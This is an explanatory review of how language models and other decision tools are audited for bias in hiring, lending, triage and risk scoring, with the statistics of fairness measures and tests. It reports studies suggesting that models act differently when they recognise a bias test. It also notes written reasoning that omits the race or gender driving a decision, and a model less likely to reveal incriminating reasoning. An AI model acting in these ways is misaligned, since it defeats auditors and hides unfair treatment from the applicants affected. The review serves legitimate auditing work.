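Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, using 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. They invented four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

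In most pairs the model gave both candidates the same answer, so those pairs do not affect the gap. It accepted only the White-named candidate in *b* = 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in *c* = 443. With *n* = 24,024 pairs, the estimated gap in favour of White names is:

(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance causes in such an estimate, is:

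√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = 37.2 / 24,024 = 0.155 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The four pairs for each advertisement are not quite independent because they share a job, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times and got the same interval.

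Small tests are nearly useless for gaps of this size. With 100 pairs and the same underlying rates, a tester would expect about four pairs to favour the White name and two to favour the Black one. The interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +7 points, so a vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the test could not rule out a gap of about 7 points.

The pairs also have to include new names, candidates and jobs. Gao and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so resending an identical application would mostly have produced the same answer. Testers who use a higher temperature should also send some identical applications several times, or they may mistake random variation for an effect of the name.

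### Audits from 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) is an early audit by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used a language model to write short scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and had people validate them. They then varied the demographic traits of the person in each of 70 scenarios, sometimes stating the traits and sometimes implying them through names and pronouns. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and ethnic minorities, as Lukk (2026) notes in a review of earlier audits in *FairFund-Bench*.

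Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) studied résumé retrieval, in which software searches for the CVs that best match a job. The software uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and ranks CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Changing the first name on a CV changes its numbers and can therefore change its rank. According to Keita and colleagues, the three embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases.

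In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in Nature, Hofmann and colleagues used no names. They varied the dialect of a text and asked models about its author. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Yet they expressed positive attitudes about African Americans when the subject came up openly, and training on human feedback seemed to widen this difference, according to Lukk's summary. A test that states each applicant's race could therefore give a reassuring result for a model that penalises some applicants for their dialect.

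### Newer models often favour women and Black candidates

Gao and colleagues repeated their test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured White names or men. Nine others significantly favoured Black names, and ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
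|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 towards White names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 towards Black names | Not significant |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 0.18 towards women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not significant | Not significant |

The smallest of these gaps, such as Gemini's on race and Gemma's on gender, are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models. The largest racial gap among the newer models was 3.01 points, for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap.

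Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suspect that it comes from post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Their explanation is plausible because the models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, but they did not test it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is their only model from 2023. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, showed the opposite preference in Anthropic's audit, so a model's date alone does not explain which group it favours.

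In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found much larger gaps when they made their prompts more realistic. They changed the names on 111 information technology CVs and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt. With a bare hiring prompt, the four open models they tested had racial gaps of about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might well include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

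With these details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with text from Meta's careers page. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest difference in interview rates was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and it reached 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction. Any bias produced by the added context favoured Black and female candidates.

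Meta's text contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have caused this, but the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases. The instructions against discrimination may have influenced which group the gaps favoured, although Gao and colleagues used no such instructions and still found gaps in favour of Black names, though smaller ones. The effect of selectivity is probably partly arithmetic, because acceptance rates can't differ much between groups when a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected so many candidates under the top-10% rule that the researchers had to replace it with an older model.

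An employer could not have found these gaps by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Newer models may be no easier to check this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

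### Why audits disagree about the direction

The same model can favour a group in one task and disadvantage it in another. Nghiem and colleagues (2024), whose results Lukk describes, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among several candidates, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when considering one person at a time.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, which ran ten published or newly built bias tests on ten leading models. When a prompt forced the models to choose between two equal candidates, they tended to choose women. They also chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions. But when they described people or interpreted ambiguous pronouns, they followed gender stereotypes. A likely reason is that developers have trained models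 harder to avoid discriminating in explicit decisions than in ordinary writing.

Age did not fit this pattern. In the forced hiring choice, the models favoured younger candidates, which matters for older applicants such as Mobley, although GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose by age. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting them as unbiased answers would reward a model for not responding. The forced choice is somewhat artificial, since a recruiter could call both candidates.

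Lukk tested how the question's format affects the result. He wrote 600 requests for financial aid, signalled race and gender through names, and gave them to 14 models. When the models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several requests, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones, and there was no measurable effect for Black claimants. These differences are tiny, and the claimant's story mattered far more. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, those whose problems came from outside causes received $469 more on average than those who had caused their own.

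Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 group comparisons they had planned before collecting the data was significant after correction for multiple tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the overall acceptance rate was 56%, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

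This is encouraging for the newer models, but it does not rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details and only 12 base profiles in each field. For rankings in lending and triage, their test could not exclude a disparity as large as the one Lukk reported. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as that of race. If an audit always lists the White candidate first, the auditors could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

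Prompt wording and model updates can also change the result. According to Keita and colleagues, An and colleagues (2024) had models write hiring decisions as emails and found that acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) audited how models judge start-ups, repeating the audit three times over 13 months with 248,400 requests in total. One model had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, although its name in the provider's system had not changed. Deployers therefore need to test their own prompt and retest it when the provider changes the model.

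### Salaries, advice, summaries and references

Employers also ask language models to estimate salaries. To test these estimates for bias, Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for each version while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, all five models gave higher average estimates for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

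These figures overstate the effect of the name because the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated the two influences on 300 CVs by combining male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. Where the line with the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Real CVs from men and women may differ in similar ways, but the researchers chose how large the difference in wording was in this test.

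A model's advice can be biased even when its factual answers are not. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025) assigned personas to models and found negligible, mostly random differences in their scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Bias was clearer when the models graded a user's answer, and pronounced when they advised the user on salary negotiations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which advice across 42 prompt templates was least favourable for names associated with Black women. An employer that tests only its screening prompt would miss this kind of bias in a careers chatbot.

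Summaries are harder to score because a small change in tone can affect the reader. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares how models describe the same CV under different names and tests whether those differences correlate with disagreement in later hiring scores. It looks at the largest differences as well as the averages, since an average near zero can hide large changes for a few candidates. It also compares names within the same race as a control, because any change of name can alter a model's wording a little. Large differences were generally less common for longer CVs and for candidates who fitted the job better.

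To test references and recommendations for discrimination, researchers often count words that describe a person as warm, such as "kind", and words that describe a person as assertive. The count can mislead when the model copies words from the CV. In Keita and colleagues' material, only the male versions of the CV contained "strong", so a model that copied the word would seem to describe men as more assertive. When the researchers removed the words that differed between the two CVs from both recommendations, most of the gap disappeared.

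Guey and colleagues could not get a reliable result from their test of reference letters. When they split the test's items in half, the two halves tended to rank the models in opposite orders. This may be partly because they used word lists for scoring instead of the original test's classifier.

Image generators need a different test, because a request for a picture of a doctor contains no applicant whose name a tester could change. The tester can instead generate many images, guess the gender and ethnicity of the invented people from their appearance, and compare each group's share with a reference. The result can depend on which reference the tester chooses. If 40% of the pictured doctors are women, the generator looks biased when the reference is 50%, but accurate when the reference is a profession in which 40% are women.

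### When another model does the scoring

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so researchers often have a second language model score them. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) uses such a judge on answers to open-ended questions that vary one personal attribute. The judge has to distinguish bias from refusals and from content the user requested. It must also decide whether the bias is relevant to the question, which is often debatable. For example, answering a man and a woman differently may be appropriate when the question is about pregnancy but not when it is about pay.

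Two AI graders can score the same answers differently. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 prompts that a Claude grader had also scored. The results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic read answers by hand and found that this was because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked.

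A judge can also be biased. Language models tend to prefer machine-written text, which could distort a comparison between a reference written by a model and one written by a human manager. *FairLMs* (2026), which describes a software library for fairness tests, warns that a bias score may reflect the test data and the scoring tool as well as the model. Testers can check a judge by giving it answers that differ only in the name and by comparing its scores with human ratings on a sample.

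### Do question-answering tests still separate models?

The best-known question-answering test is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), with 58,492 items in 11 categories. Each item describes a short scene and asks a question whose possible answers are two people or groups and "not enough information". For example, a scene might mention a grandfather and his grandson outside a shop and then ask who struggled with the phone. The ambiguous version gives no evidence of who struggled, so the correct answer is "not enough information". Another version adds a sentence that makes one person the correct answer.

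*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the scoring formula for ambiguous items. Let *A* be the share of correct answers and *r* the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype:

bias score = 100 × (1 − *A*) × (2*r* − 1)

If a model answers 90 of 100 ambiguous items correctly and eight of its ten errors follow the stereotype, the score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. A model scores zero if it always chooses "not enough information", but also if it guesses and its guesses follow and contradict the stereotype equally often, so accuracy should be reported with the score.

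BBQ no longer separates leading models on gender. Guey and colleagues tested ten models on small sets of their own items built to BBQ's design, so their figures are not official BBQ scores. All ten scored between −0.01 and 0.01 on gender, on a scale where 1 would mean always following the stereotype. The test separated them no better on social class. On age, the models still differed widely, with some leaning towards the stereotype and others against it. A near-perfect average could therefore hide bias in the category an employer most needs to know about.

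Other tests find differences between models but rank them in different orders. Guey and colleagues measured agreement among eight tests on a scale from 0 to 1 and got 0.07 for gender, no better than random rankings. Adding six weaker models did not increase the agreement. A buyer who picks the "least biased" model on one leaderboard may therefore find a different model ranked first on another.

Lower scores can also mislead within one test. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten open models in eight languages. The models' average stereotype scores were lower in every other language than in English, but their scores for individual items were as far from neutral as in English. Results may also depend on how testers access a model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results obtained through a developer's interface do not reliably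 apply to the chatbot version.

AI companies publish some results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered three subjects under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, the BBQ benchmark and election integrity. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 used the same three headings. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra begins with the seven points that the company considers most important. These are mainly about cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, and whether the model stays within its instructions, and none concerns unequal treatment of groups.

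These priorities make sense for a general-purpose model, but they leave most of the testing to deployers, because choosing "not enough information" on a BBQ question is a different task from ranking 200 CVs for a sales job.

### What a name tells a model

Most of these audits rely on names, which suggest a person's education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender, as Keita and colleagues point out. A name can also suggest age, because names go in and out of fashion. If the White names in a test were popular in the 1950s and the Black names in the 1990s, a gap in the results might reflect age rather than race. Stating the same age in both applications, as Gao and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

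Class is harder to remove. Suppose a model marks down a distinctively Black name because people with that name have lower average incomes. Black applicants still bear most of the penalty, so the finding matters for disparate impact. But the gap could be smaller with names that are common among well-off Black families, and a test with only a few names cannot show this. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group. Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran both used the same 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender, so their studies share any quirks of that list.

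A name can also be too weak a signal for a model to associate it with a group, in which case a gap of zero does not show how the model treats that group. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models to identify the group behind 504 complete profiles, which also listed affiliations and sometimes a language. The models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but for only 48% of Native American profiles and 8% of White ones. These two rates were low mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check this, and they acknowledge that weak signals could have reduced the gaps they measured.

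Real applications contain clues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Mobley's degree is also from Morehouse, but these were general-purpose models, so the result is little evidence about Workday's software. The colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways. Karvonen and Marks argue that race was at least partly responsible, because the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other data.

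Employers that hide names before screening should therefore include such clues in their tests. A useful set of tests would vary the name in some applications and the college, memberships or writing style in others.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Four applications that differ only in the name, each name suggesting a different racial group, closely resemble a bias test, and models may treat them differently from real applications. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examined this for gender by varying how obvious a task's purpose was. According to Lukk, prompts that resembled an evaluation drew more socially desirable answers.

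In his own study, Lukk compared obvious and disguised tests. The models first divided the $10,000 among people whose requests differed only in the name. For race, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between groups was $36. Lukk then gave each claimant a different story and rotated the names so that every group had every story equally often across the test. Equal splits almost disappeared, and the gap rose to $121. For gender, it rose from $25 to $102.

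The models may have recognised the obvious test, but Lukk accepts that there are other explanations. The prompts may have resembled examples from training, or the models may have chosen equal shares because that is the right answer when two people have the same need.

Vohra and Ravikiran found some evidence that language models treat equal candidates equally. The models they tested ranked otherwise identical applications as tied every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But when asked to say in their own words what the request was for, the models called both versions a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models ranked the applications as tied because they treat equal candidates equally or because they recognised a test.

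How often models appear to recognize a test also depends on how testers ask. In free answers about the disguised version, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. When they had to choose from a list of purposes, they picked a fairness test 70% of the time. They also picked it 74% of the time for a control version with no racial difference, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer.

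A disguised test is more like real screening, but the varied applications add noise, which makes small gaps harder to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran measured this by planting gaps of known size in their triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but their results for planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 were compatible with no gap.

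## Why can no test show that a system is free of bias?

A large test with realistic prompts can find fairly small gaps between groups, but it cannot show that a system has no bias. The common measures of fairness conflict, so a system that does well on one can do badly on another. Any sample can also miss a gap that is small enough. And a result applies only to the groups, data, software version and use that the tester examined.

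### The common measures of fairness conflict

Most of the tests described so far compare selection rates or answers to matched applications. A deployer that later learns how people turned out can also compare a system's mistakes. Take a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. Everyone it scores belongs in one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffends | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
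| Does not reoffend | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The counts in these cells give four rates for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends: (TP + FN) / everyone.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses: FN / (TP + FN).
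- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend: TP / (TP + FP).

Equal selection rates require the tool to flag the same share of each group. Equal error rates require the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR) in each group. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) requires that flagged people be equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to.

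All three sound reasonable, but a simple identity connects them. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 400 of 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500 people, so the false-positive rate is 0.20. In the second, it correctly flags 160 of 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, so the rate is 0.05. In total, it flags 50% of the first group and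 20% of the second. The developer can make the false-positive rates equal only by giving up equal predictive values or equal false-negative rates.

This conflict was at the centre of a dispute about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 investigative journalists argued that it was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how they compared scores in Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the following two years. They counted every score above "low" as a flag. Their counts give these rates:

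| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score had about the same predictive value for both groups. Each side was right about the measure it had chosen. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the identity to show that a score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates when the base rates differ. A higher cut-off did not remove the imbalance.

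The same identity shows how much the base rates matter. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for White defendants as for Black defendants, the FPR would still have been only 27% for White defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year datasets, so the percentages in the table are less certain than they look. But the identity holds for any set of counts, so corrected data could change the size of the conflict but would remove it only if the base rates were equal or the predictions perfect.

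*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability, such as the probability that someone will reoffend. These scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group reoffend. Calibrated scores can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. This is true whether a person or a computer assigns the scores.

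Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that uses only averages. Let *a* be the average score of reoffenders and *b* the average score of non-reoffenders, the same in both groups. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so *p*₁ = *p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b* in the first group, and likewise in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*a* − *b*)

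If the base rates differ, *a* − *b* must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every reoffender must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of measures, however long, can certify a model as fair if the two groups' data differ. Each basic measure in their proof compares one average between the groups, such as the share flagged. However many of these averages match, another differs, and a critic can make it the next criterion. But under the theorem, any difference in the data counts as potential unfairness, even one that harms nobody. The theorem rules out a certificate of complete fairness, but it gives no reason to think that a model that passes a sensible checklist is harmful.

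### Approximate fairness is often possible

Few deployers need exactly equal rates. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the two error rates and the predictive value to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations that met all three conditions when the base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

In the earlier example, suppose the second group's base rate is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If its PPV is 0.77 and its FNR is still 0.2, its FPR is 16%, compared with 20% in the first group, so every measure is within five points of the first group's. With a base rate of 0.2, the five-point tolerance is not enough. Even if the second group's PPV falls to 0.75 and its FNR to 0.15, the lowest values the tolerance allows, its FPR reaches only 7%.

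Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect predictions. The two results are compatible because a five-point tolerance is quite loose. It may be too loose when the outcome is rare. False-positive rates of 1% and 4% differ by less than five points, but the tool wrongly flags people in one group four times as often.

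Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met their conditions. For predicting employment in New York, they found acceptable selections of every size they considered, whether they compared groups by race or by sex. For Ukrainian students' results in German, they found none when comparing rural students, with a base rate of 27%, and urban students, with a base rate of 9%. The search used the true outcomes, so it can show that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. Fair selections are harder to find when groups are defined by race and sex together, because base rates differ at least as much between these groups as between groups defined by either one.

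A deployer can also choose the measure that suits the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since the main danger is missing someone. It suggests equal false-positive rates for detention, because each false positive is a person detained who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets.

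A system may be able to meet one such standard with little loss of accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that making predictions fairer in several public programmes caused almost no loss of accuracy. Their finding concerns the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, not the conflict between fairness measures.

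Analysts have to choose the measure before they see the results. With the COMPAS data, an analyst who chose afterwards could have reported either a large racial disparity or almost none. The measure also has to match the law that applies. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, warn that a measure borrowed from machine-learning research may have no bearing on whether a company complies with its industry's rules.

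### A sample cannot rule out every gap

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The impact ratio is exactly 1.00, but a different 200 applicants could have produced a different ratio. The usual confidence interval uses the logarithm of the ratio, because halving and doubling are then changes of the same size. With selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of the logarithm is:

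√[(1 − *s*₁)/(*s*₁*n*₁) + (1 − *s*₂)/(*s*₂*n*₂)] = √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.141

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the 95% interval runs from −0.277 to 0.277, which corresponds to ratios of about 0.76 to 1.32. Even with a perfect result, the employer cannot exclude a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

A significance test on the same figures would find no significant difference. A vendor might present this result as evidence that there is no difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes this error as common across the life and natural sciences. The groups may be equal, or the sample may be too small to reveal a gap.

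For very small groups, even the most extreme result can fail to reach statistical significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before a test can detect any disadvantage. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. With 34 members, the probability of 34 rejections under equal treatment is 0.9³⁴, or 2.8%, which is still above the 2.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction. An employer using this tool could therefore reject all 20 of its Native American applicants and truthfully report no statistically significant disparity.

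### Testing for a tolerable gap

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester decides in advance how large a gap would be tolerable, then tries to show that the real gap is smaller. The method comes from drug regulation, where it is used to show that two medicines are equivalent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the tolerable gap on the smallest difference that would matter.

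Huang and Hooker turn the four-fifths threshold into such a limit. If the lowest tolerable ratio is 0.80, the highest is 1/0.80, or 1.25. They test two hypotheses: that the true ratio is 0.80 or lower, and that it is 1.25 or higher. They can reject both at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits, and the system then passes. It fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range. In all other cases, the verdict is "insufficient information".

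The verdicts can differ sharply from those of a significance test, as these invented results show:

| Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Ratio | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.26 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 1.04 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
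| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.96 | Significant | Pass |
| 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.76 | Significant | Fail |

The system in the third row passes even though it almost certainly selects one group less often. A pass means that the gap is within the chosen tolerance, and someone has to defend that choice.

The test also needs a lot of data. If two groups both have a true selection rate of 50%, the employer needs about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If the rate is 10%, it needs about 3,100 in each. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan group sizes for other measures, including error rates.

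A demanding standard of proof is less suitable for an early warning. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that missing a serious disparity at that stage may be worse than raising a false alarm. A deployer might therefore investigate a suspicious gap long before it has enough data to prove a violation.

Anterior, a health-care vendor, used a tolerance of this kind to test its own product. The software uses language models to check whether a treatment meets an insurer's rules, and either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. It compares groups by error rate rather than approval rate because medical need can legitimately differ between them, and it sets the tolerance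 at five percentage points in either direction.

The software disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 1.7 points lower for women to 0.7 points higher, well within the tolerance. The results for age and socioeconomic status (inferred from insurance type) were also within it. But the records gave a usable race or ethnicity in only 920 cases. After adjustment for the insurer's guideline and for age, the interval for race ran from −5.0 to 5.7 points, just outside the limits. Selvaraj and colleagues called the evidence on race inconclusive, but they could also have truthfully reported "no significant difference" because the interval included zero.

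Their five-point tolerance is generous for a system with an error rate of about 6%, because one group's rate could be almost 11% and still be within it. The measure also combines wrongful approvals, which get a patient's treatment covered, with unnecessary referrals to a human reviewer, which can delay it. If one group had more wrongful approvals and another had more unnecessary referrals, the two groups could still have the same total error rate.

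A test's estimate of uncertainty can be wrong. Huang and Hooker reanalysed car-insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies for one driver profile in 923 postcode areas. Pricing software returns the same price every time for the same profile, so the usual formula for random variation does not apply. A test for proxies checks how much the apparent effect of a pricing factor changes when the analyst accounts for race. With the usual formula, this test flagged none of the companies, but with the corrected formula it flagged 16.

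With controls for risk and location, all 34 companies charged $34 to $158 more a year in areas with mostly minority residents. The insurance industry disputes the measure of risk in these data, and Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any company. The reversal still shows that an audit can miss a disparity because of a statistical formula that few buyers would think to question.

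### Untested groups and biased labels

A system that passes a bias test for one characteristic can fail it for another. COMPAS had similar predictive value for Black and White defendants, but ProPublica found a larger difference by sex. Among people with a high-risk score, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the score the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. The public argument was mostly about Black and White defendants, so *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

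The outcome that the tester treats as the truth may also be biased. ProPublica counted new arrests, not new offences. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A tool that predicted every arrest perfectly would have no false positives, no false negatives and a predictive value of 100% in both groups. It would pass every test of error rates, yet it would flag people in the first group 50% more often even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

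More data would not reveal a mistake in the labels themselves. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same problem. Anterior's test has a milder version: if the nurses and the software make the same mistake about a group of patients, the test counts their agreement as correct.

### Results that do not carry over

Karvonen and Marks showed that a model that appears to have little bias in one test can show more when the prompt changes. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated gaps by race and gender in hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks adapted two of those tests and at first got similar results. But when they added details about the employer, larger gaps appeared despite the same instructions. The effect of combining several details was unpredictable, so a test with one employer's prompt is weak evidence about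 how a model will behave with another's.

Image generators can be just as sensitive. *Position* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing "a person" with "one person" in the prompt changed the demographic mix of the people pictured. Two researchers can therefore test the same model competently and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody can tell why unless they publish their prompts and settings.

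A new population can change the results even if the software and its error rates stay the same. If a tool has false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%, then 80% of its flags are correct when half the people have the outcome it predicts, but only 50% are correct when a fifth of them do. In hiring, the results of a vendor's test on earlier applicants can likewise change with new applicants, and employers still need to analyse each job separately.

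Other software may also undo a fair result. Huang and Hooker cite Huang and Shimao (2025), who show that fair estimates of insurance costs do not guarantee fair prices, because insurers then adjust prices to what customers will pay. They also describe Lambrecht and Tucker's (2019) study of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The delivery algorithm was gender-neutral but showed the advertisement to fewer women, because other advertisers had driven up the price of reaching women. A test of the algorithm without the advertising auction could have missed this.

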